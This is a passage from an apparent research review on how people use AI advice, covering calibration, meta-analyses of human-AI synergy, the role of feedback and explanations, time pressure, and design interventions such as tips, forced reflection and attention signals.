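To decide whether to accept advice, people also need to know how likely they are to be right without it. Psychologists call people well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, such as when they feel 75% sure and are right 75% of the time. Someone might feel 85% sure of their answers but be right only 65% of the time. If a well-calibrated AI is 75% sure of the opposite answer, this person will keep their own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

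In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. Two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The researchers told them the AI was better than the average person but not as good as the best. Participants had up to a minute per photograph, and almost nobody ran out of time.

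People's answers on the photographs without AI estimates measured their ability and calibration. About 80% of people were overconfident, and on average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points on average, but 68% of the people who saw its estimates would have done better by copying them every time.

Better-calibrated people gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, each standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an extra gain of about 1.4 percentage points. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, at nearly 10 points. Overconfident people did worse mainly on photographs where the AI was right, which suggests they relied on it too little, while underconfident people did worse mainly where it was wrong, which suggests they relied on it too much. Teaching people to trust the AI more would therefore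 suit those who are overconfident but harm those who are underconfident.

Caplin and colleagues also estimated how perfect calibration would affect inequality in accuracy, which they measured as the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The AI reduced this gap from 5.8 points to 3.9, and they estimated that perfect calibration would reduce it further, to 2.3.

That calculation assumes that calibration itself causes the larger gains. The study measured people's calibration but didn't try to change it, and participants got no feedback on their answers. It therefore shows who benefits from an AI but not whether anyone can learn to benefit more. Well-calibrated people may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they look at each photograph. Caplin and colleagues did control for scores on a short intelligence test, which hardly changed the result.

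Their measure of calibration also compares average confidence with average accuracy, so it can miss that someone has no idea which of their answers are wrong. Someone who feels 75% sure about every face and is right about 75% of them counts as perfectly calibrated. That person knows when to defer to a very confident AI, but can't tell which of their own answers most need checking.

Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved people's calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. Participants in their own experiment received no such training, and the researchers leave open whether it would help people work with an AI. To find out, researchers would have to give calibration training to half the participants, chosen at random, and then measure how often each half accepted right and wrong advice.

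## Pooled analyses of feedback and joint performance

Estimating how much feedback usually helps takes more than one teaching experiment, so researchers use meta-analysis, which converts the results of many experiments to a common scale and averages them. The main meta-analyses of people working with AI measure joint performance. A re-analysis of one compares experiments where participants were told the right answers with experiments where they weren't.

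### An easy test and a hard one

Researchers can compare people who have AI advice with people working alone. An improvement on this test is called human augmentation. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the pair also has to beat the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

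| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both tasks show augmentation, but only the bird task shows synergy. The gain on hotel reviews doesn't require any skill in using advice, since someone who copied the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and answered the rest alone would also be right about 69% of the time. Copying at random always gives an accuracy between the person's and the AI's, so it can't explain the result for birds. On that task, people must have had some ability to tell when the AI was right.

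To combine tasks with different scoring, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g:

$$g = c\times\frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

The standard deviation is how much scores vary between people, and c is a small correction for experiments with few participants. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of about 5 points. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation, and the better of the person and the AI for synergy. The synergy test is slightly too strict because it uses the better of two measured averages, which luck may have raised.

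### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People did much better with an AI than alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the better of the two:

| | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
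| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose between options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation often combines work that needs human insight with routine work that an AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

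The effects also vary widely around the average. Of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks, 44% were positive, so synergy is fairly common even though the average for these tasks is negative.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The scoring probably contributes too. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations studied, so they could nearly always ignore the advice. Ignoring it scores zero on the synergy test if the person is better than the AI, but below zero if the AI is better. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024), a review of 44 articles on experts, concluded that the person and the AI must perform at similar, high levels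 for the combination to beat both of them alone.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and people again did better with an AI than alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of these effect sizes had a measurement of the AI alone, and their average synergy was −0.35. Synergy was greater when the person and the AI did separate parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons don't establish causes.

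### Experiments with and without feedback

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed all 74 papers it covered. They first posted their results in December 2025 and revised them in August 2026. Two members of the team independently read each paper and recorded whether participants in each experimental condition received outcome feedback during the main task. The team settled disagreements with a third judgment.

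Only 10 papers had conditions with outcome feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. In nearly all of them, participants received feedback after every case. The typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy with a method called robust Bayesian meta-regression. It fits many statistical models, some in which feedback is related to synergy and some in which it isn't, and some that allow for journals preferring positive results. It then averages the models, giving more weight to those that explain the data better. The estimates of g, with 95% credible intervals, were:

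| | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

(Each figure is the median of a range of plausible values, so the columns don't subtract exactly.)

The evidence for an overall difference is weak. The Bayes factor, which measures how far the data should shift the odds between two hypotheses, was 2.36. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that feedback was related to synergy should now think it about 70% likely. For experiments with explanations, the Bayes factor was 21, which would raise the same person's probability from 50% to about 95%. For experiments without explanations, it was 0.59, which is slight evidence that feedback made no difference.

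Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because an AI can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, as ChatGPT did in the hotel-review experiment, and someone who never learns the right answer may just become more persuaded by the wrong one. With feedback, people could notice which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

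The harm from explanations without feedback is better established than the benefit from explanations with feedback. The estimate without feedback is clearly below zero and comes from 148 effect sizes. The estimate with feedback comes from 24, and its interval runs from a small loss to a moderate gain. The 2024 meta-analysis found almost the same average synergy with explanations (−0.25) as without them (−0.21). If Berger and colleagues are right, we can learn little from that comparison about what explanations can do, because few people who saw them also got feedback.

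### Why the comparison doesn't show that feedback caused the gain

None of the 74 papers randomly varied whether participants received outcome feedback. The comparison is therefore across experiments, and those with feedback may have had easier tasks, a weaker AI or more motivated participants. Liang and colleagues came close to testing the effect of feedback when they gave half of their students accuracy summaries, but students couldn't learn from a summary which of their answers were wrong.

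Differences in whether the person or the AI was better alone could account for the whole apparent effect of feedback. In the 2024 meta-analysis, average synergy was 1.00 higher when the person was better alone than when the AI was. If feedback had no effect, but the person was better in 58% of the effect sizes with feedback and 24% of those without, average synergy would still be 0.34 higher with feedback, which matches Berger and colleagues' estimate. These shares are invented, but they fit the real total of 121.

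Berger and colleagues partly checked for this. They repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one of the characteristics that the 2024 meta-analysis had examined, and experiments with feedback always had higher synergy. That makes it less likely that any one of these characteristics explains the whole difference. But one could still explain most of it, and several together could explain all of it. The 12 characteristics also don't include the number of cases, practice or payment, any of which could affect how well people use an AI.

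There are also fewer than 98 independent comparisons. Two papers, one on predicting reoffending and the other on product reviews and law-school admission questions, supplied at least 48 of the effect sizes with feedback. Only four of the ten papers with feedback also included explanations. The statistical model accounts for similarity between effect sizes from the same paper, but four papers can't represent every kind of task.

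The two teams also counted different numbers of effect sizes with explanations. The 2024 meta-analysis reported 142. Berger and colleagues took this information from the earlier team's data, but the groups they compared add up to 172. The difference of 30 is larger than the 24 effect sizes that combine explanations with feedback, so the main finding could depend on how the conditions were sorted.

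Even if feedback did raise synergy, that may be because learning the right answer after each case made people better at the task itself, rather than better at using the AI's advice. Hedges' g also combines over-reliance and under-reliance in a single score, so the pooled result doesn't show which of them feedback reduces.

The analysis could understate how useful feedback is, because people need time to learn from it and most papers reported only average performance over the whole task, including the early cases. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets that recorded each case in order. Over time, people relied more on an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. This is more direct evidence of learning than a comparison between papers. Still, people can learn that an AI is generally better without learning to recognise its mistakes.

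Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly, and a basic one wouldn't need to be very large. If the true effect were 0.34, an experiment with two groups of about 140 people, treated identically except for feedback, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether feedback works better with explanations would take four groups and many more people.

### Time pressure in the pooled studies

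Neither the 2024 meta-analysis nor the re-analysis recorded whether participants had a time limit, so their data don't show how many experiments imposed time pressure. Berger and colleagues did record whether participants had several tasks at once. None of the 370 effect sizes came from such an experiment, and all came from laboratory or online settings. The apparent benefit of feedback was therefore found among people who could give the task their full attention.

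No meta-analysis seems to have pooled the effect of time pressure on the use of AI advice, but reviews of workload offer some help. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies of people who made errors by following automated systems. They found such errors even among people with a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the system's output was hard to check. Many researchers had believed that the errors occurred only when people had several tasks. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing cognitive load, but few of the studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with the system than without it.

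*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 more recent studies without pooling their results. It cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues that listed time pressure, workload and complexity among the causes of over-reliance. Romeo and Conti selected studies of over-reliance, and Lyell and Coiera selected studies in which automation led to errors, so neither review could show how often pressure makes people ignore good advice.

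*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) measured the reverse relationship, the effect of AI on workload. This meta-analysis included 21 studies with a total of 2,885 health care professionals. AI that writes up notes from consultations reduced the effort clinicians reported, although that estimate pools only two studies. AI for reading scans or advising on decisions had mixed effects and sometimes increased workload. None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of over-reliance or of the burden of checking the AI's output, so they don't show whether clinicians who felt less burdened checked the output better.

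A future meta-analysis of time pressure would need to separate experiments by when the advice appears. In the 2024 pool, 236 effect sizes came from designs where people saw the advice together with the case, and 114 from designs where they saw it after giving their own answer. In timed experiments, time pressure generally raised reliance when the advice came with the case, but cutting the time to reconsider usually lowered reliance when people answered first. An average across both designs could be near zero even if time pressure had a strong effect in each.

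## Instruction tested under time pressure or on hard tasks

Employers want training to work on busy days, but testing people without pressure after training can't show whether it will. To test this directly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to instruction or no instruction, and to high or low pressure, and then check whether pressure harms the instructed group's decisions less.

### The four-cell test

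This design produces four groups. The table below uses invented accuracies to show three results that instruction could have:

| | Low pressure | High pressure | Loss from pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Instruction that helps everyone equally | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Instruction that protects against pressure | 85% | 82% | 3 points |
| Instruction that works only without pressure | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

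An experiment without pressure would find the same five-point gain in all three cases. If instruction helps everyone equally, it is worth having, but a deadline still hurts the performance of people who took the course as much as anyone else's. An experiment with only the high-pressure groups would show whether the course helps people under pressure, but not whether a five-point gain was the whole benefit or what remained of a larger one.

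The full test needs many people because detecting a difference between two gains takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single gain of the same size. The simple feedback experiment outlined in the discussion of pooled results would need about 280 people to detect a benefit from feedback. A four-cell version would need about 1,100 to detect a change of the same size in that benefit, and about 4,500 to detect a change half that size.

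The pressure should also start after the lesson. In the queue experiments, busy participants served more customers and so got more practice with the algorithm. If the queue ran from the start, participants under high load who had no instruction might catch up through practice alone. Instruction would then seem useless under pressure, even though it had sped up learning. Giving everyone the same number of practice cases before the queue starts would avoid this.

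### How close existing experiments come

No published experiment on AI advice appears to have randomly varied both instruction and time pressure and reported results for all four combinations. This gap exists despite researchers' interest in how people use algorithms. The journal issue described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* drew 319 submissions, and its published papers include 14 incentivized experiments and eight field experiments.

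Several studies have part of the design needed to test whether instruction helps under time pressure. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, each shown with an AI's answer and its confidence. They could accept the answer or choose one of 16 categories themselves. Only the payment scheme varied, while the tutorial and time limit were the same for everyone. A four-cell version could test both instruction and time pressure by giving half of the participants a lesson on the AI's mistakes and half of each group more time.

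*Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* tested instruction in two field experiments. Managers ordered stock better after receiving information about an algorithm's good and bad past performance. The experiments were not designed to vary how rushed the managers were.

Zhi and colleagues varied how much time people had, but crossed this with access to a chatbot rather than with teaching. They point out that earlier studies favouring late access gave people plenty of time, so the benefits might not appear under a deadline. The benefits of any lesson tested on people who weren't in a hurry might not appear under a deadline either.

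### Teaching people about an algorithm while customers wait

The 2022 working paper by Snyder and colleagues comes closest to testing instruction under time pressure. They designed the experiment with ReUp Education, a company whose coaches use algorithms in their work with students. Participants made recommendations to a series of customers and relied very little on the algorithm, even though relying on it improved their performance. Reliance rose with customer load.

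Snyder and colleagues then tested several "learning interventions", which raised reliance further. The most effective ones described the algorithm's benefits in abstract terms. In their abstract, they report only the effect on reliance. They don't state whether they taught people at more than one load or whether the teaching led to better recommendations, so the result can't show that instruction reduces the harm from pressure.

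Better recommendations are likely, since these participants were ignoring an algorithm that would have helped them. Describing an algorithm's benefits doesn't help anyone spot a bad suggestion, but it could still protect people under pressure by giving them a better default. In the earlier worked example, the person was right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. With time to check only half the cases, the person reached 82% accuracy by keeping their own guess on the rest and 87% by accepting the AI's answer.

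Suppose a one-line lesson tells people to take the AI's answer whenever they can't check it. The lesson would not change accuracy when people had time, but would raise it by five percentage points when they didn't. In a four-cell test, the lesson would seem to protect people against time pressure, although nobody had learned to recognise bad advice. The RAIR would rise from 50% to 100% and the RSR would fall from 100% to 50%. If the person were more accurate than the AI, with the same figures reversed, the lesson would lower accuracy by five points. A four-cell test should therefore report both scores as well as accuracy.

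One guess is that abstract descriptions worked best because they take no effort to apply. People who learned from an example have to compare it with each new customer, while "this algorithm is good" applies to every customer. Snyder's summary of the published article covers load and algorithm quality but not teaching, so the teaching result comes from the working paper.

The published instructions described the algorithm in general terms. Participants in the group with high load and the better algorithm read that they could think of it as a tool that polls hundreds of people about which jokes they like. So even "untaught" participants in such experiments may have had a little instruction.

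### Short tips in a virtual kitchen

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tested instruction on an easier and a harder version of the same task. Players assigned jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, trying to make four burgers in as few game steps as possible. Each burger had to be chopped, cooked and plated, in that order. The chef was quick at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, and the server was the opposite. Players could learn these speeds only by assigning jobs. The difficult choice was whether to give an idle worker a job they were slow at or keep them free for one that suited them better.

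The researchers used machine learning to find a short tip for each version. They first trained a program to play well, which gave a value Q*(s, a) for every action a in every situation s, assuming perfect play afterwards. They then took records of people playing without tips and scored each possible tip by the choices it would have led to:

$$\text{score of a tip}=\frac{1}{\text{number of games}}\sum_{\text{games}}\ \sum_{\text{steps}} Q^{*}(\text{situation},\ \text{action with the tip})$$

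The "action with the tip" is the action the tip recommends when the tip applies and the player's own action otherwise. The tip with the highest score corrects the mistakes that hurt performance most, which may not be the most common ones.

In the easier version, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. In the harder version, another 1,011 people played two rounds with all three workers and then four without the chef. Within each version, the researchers randomly assigned players to receive the machine-learned tip, one of two other tips or no tip.

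| | With all three workers | After losing the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned tip | "Chef should never plate" | "Server should cook twice" |
| Played perfectly in the final round, no tip | 24% | Under 1% |
| Played perfectly in the final round, with this tip | 35% | 19% |
| Average steps in the final round, with this tip | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Fewest possible steps | 20 | 34 |

The tip raised the share of perfect games by 11 percentage points in the easier version and by more than 18 in the harder one. After losing the chef, players without a tip needed four rounds to reach the level that players with this tip reached in one. On these figures, instruction reduced how much difficulty hurt performance.

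The comparison between versions is weaker than a four-cell test because the two versions used different tips and different numbers of rounds. Players in the harder version also had to abandon a strategy they had just learned. The harder version's tip may have helped more because it contained something almost nobody would discover alone. Speed referred to game steps rather than seconds of thought, so the experiment doesn't show that a tip helps someone who has no time to think about it.

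A correct tip could also make players do worse. For comparison, the researchers gave some players a tip based on how often the best strategy used each action. In the harder version of the game, this tip was "Sous-chef should plate twice". Perfect play includes this step, but it applies to the end of the game, when little can change, and players who saw the tip did worse than those with no tip. Experienced players most often recommended "Server should cook once", which improved the average result but ruled out a perfect game.

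In the harder version, players who saw the machine-learned tip followed it and also increasingly adopted other parts of the best strategy that nobody had told them about, which suggests they were learning the task rather than just obeying the tip.

### Why players rejected a good tip

Even so, 24% to 48% of players followed the tip that the server should cook twice, depending on the round, compared with 83% to 88% for the tip that the server should cook once. Players with no tip had the server cook once about as often, so that tip matched what people would have done anyway.

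Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, analysed comments from the 247 players who had seen the better tip, then surveyed 60 new players. Some treated the tip as a rule they had to follow, others as a hint, an experiment or something to ignore until they got stuck. In the survey, 65% agreed that the tip felt counterintuitive, 57% that following it had led to bad results and 47% that it was hard to work out how to follow it. Starting in the second round after losing the chef, people who reported any of these three problems were less likely to intend to follow the tip.

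Having the server cook twice is necessary for a perfect game, but a player who gets the rest of the plan wrong can do worse than with a simpler strategy. One player followed the tip at once, took 41 steps, dropped it and then took 38 in every remaining round. Another followed it in all four rounds and achieved the minimum of 34 in three of them. The first player responded sensibly to a bad result, much like the doctor in the earlier model who loses confidence in a good AI.

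Players who intended to follow the tip did not always manage to. Intention was significantly correlated with behaviour only in the last two rounds, and only modestly (0.29 and 0.32). The survey was small and involved many correlations, so some may be due to chance. Players also described the obstacles after the game, when a poor score could have affected their view of the tip.

These findings suggest that time pressure would interfere with some lessons more than others. A counterintuitive tip pays off only after a few attempts, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that people need time to fit it into their work. The whole game took new players about half an hour, so four rounds probably took 15 to 20 minutes. A worker with a queue can't easily spend that long getting worse results, and may stick with the familiar method even after reading about a better one. It would make sense to let staff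 practise such a tip on a quiet day. A tip that people readily accept needs less practice, but may only describe what they already do.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Designers can also change how the AI presents its advice, without teaching users. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt a quick decision so that people think about the case. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them.

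Participants with a forcing design either chose for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong advice when they would have decided better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

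Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors of judgment. This is some evidence for changing the decision process instead of training the person. But learning about general biases differs from practicing with a particular AI's mistakes, so such comparisons don't show whether forcing functions or that kind of practice would work better under time pressure.

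Forcing designs add time to every case. In the alien puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the advice took 3 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw it immediately. Under time pressure, the difference was 14 seconds. A compulsory wait can add as much as 30 seconds, but it adds less if people use it for thinking they would have done anyway.

In a queue, these extra seconds also delay the customers waiting behind. Suppose a clerk takes 60 seconds per customer on average and a customer arrives every two minutes. Each customer then spends an average of 2 minutes waiting and being served, by the queue formula given earlier. Adding 14 seconds per customer would raise that total to 3.2 minutes, and adding 30 seconds would raise it to 6. Imposing the 30-second wait on only one customer in ten would keep the total to about 2.2 minutes, so it matters a great deal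 whether the system can identify the cases that deserve a delay.

Delaying advice may also make people use it less. In *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a study of teams making predictions, earlier advice led to better decisions because teams adopted it more readily. Earlier advice also led them to put less effort into working out together what drove the outcomes. A team that will face similar cases without the AI might therefore accept somewhat worse decisions now to understand such cases better.

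Showing people more information on the screen is an alternative to instruction, but it can take effort to read. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested decisions about managing diabetes and found that explanations in words and the AI's confidence levels significantly improved accuracy. Charts of past performance brought only a borderline improvement, which the researchers attribute to the effort of reading them. Feedback about an AI's record may be more useful during practice than when someone has to decide a case quickly.

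### Flagging a case or naming the action

An AI can also mark a decision as important (an attention signal) without recommending what to do (an action signal). INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment that tested both signals on about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. The AI revealed the best move at critical moments in some games, only marked those moments as critical in others, and gave no help in the rest.

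Both signals improved play overall. Action signals helped more with the immediate move, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. The researchers think that a player who copies a move has thought less about the position and is less prepared for the next moves. Attention signals made players slow down, and their play improved both on that move and afterwards. For expert players, an attention signal gave over 70% of the benefit of an action signal, while weaker players gained less from it.

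This damage came from following highly accurate AI moves, and it probably depends on decisions being linked. A chess player who accepts the AI's move has to continue from a position they didn't choose, whereas a radiologist who accepts one finding starts afresh with the next patient. Someone who repeatedly copies an AI may still lose the habit of examining cases, but the chess result doesn't show how quickly that happens when the cases are unrelated.

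People can't copy a wrong answer from an attention signal, but these signals may lead them to neglect cases the AI hasn't flagged. Attention signals help only people who have time to think and know enough to find the answer. The researchers therefore recommend reliable action signals when speed is critical or people have little attention to spare, as when a pilot has to avoid a collision. This recommendation is reasonable, but it is based on their judgment rather than on a comparison of the two signals under different time limits.

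### Help for seconds, minutes and repeated work

The time each approach takes limits where it can be useful:

| Approach | Time it takes | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the action | A few seconds to accept | Decisions in seconds, with a reliable AI |
| Flagging the case | Extra thought on flagged cases only | Decisions in minutes, by experienced people |
| Answering before seeing advice | 3 to 14 seconds per case in the alien puzzles | Decisions in minutes, where wrong advice is fairly common |
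| Compulsory wait | Up to 30 seconds per case | A few important cases |
| Lesson or tip | Minutes of reading and practice, mostly once | Repeated work with similar cases |

When a decision takes seconds, people need nearly all the help beforehand. A 30-second wait, for example, would use up all the time allowed in the hotel-review experiment. A simple rule learned in advance, such as when to accept the AI's answer unchecked, takes almost no time to apply.

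When people have several minutes per case, asking them to answer before they see the AI's advice guards against neglecting the case, but it won't help people who neglect the advice. They are more likely to benefit from practice that shows them which of their own answers tend to be wrong.

In repeated work, people take a lesson once, while answering first adds time to every case. A 20-minute lesson takes as long as adding 14 seconds to each of 86 cases, so someone who handles 40 cases a day would recover the time in just over two days. This assumes that the lesson would reduce mistakes as much as answering first does, which nobody has shown. Lessons about an AI's weak points also go out of date when the developer updates the system, and staff may keep distrusting it on cases it now handles well. Answering first doesn't require knowing where the AI fails, so an employer could keep that requirement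 after each update until there is enough feedback to write a new lesson.
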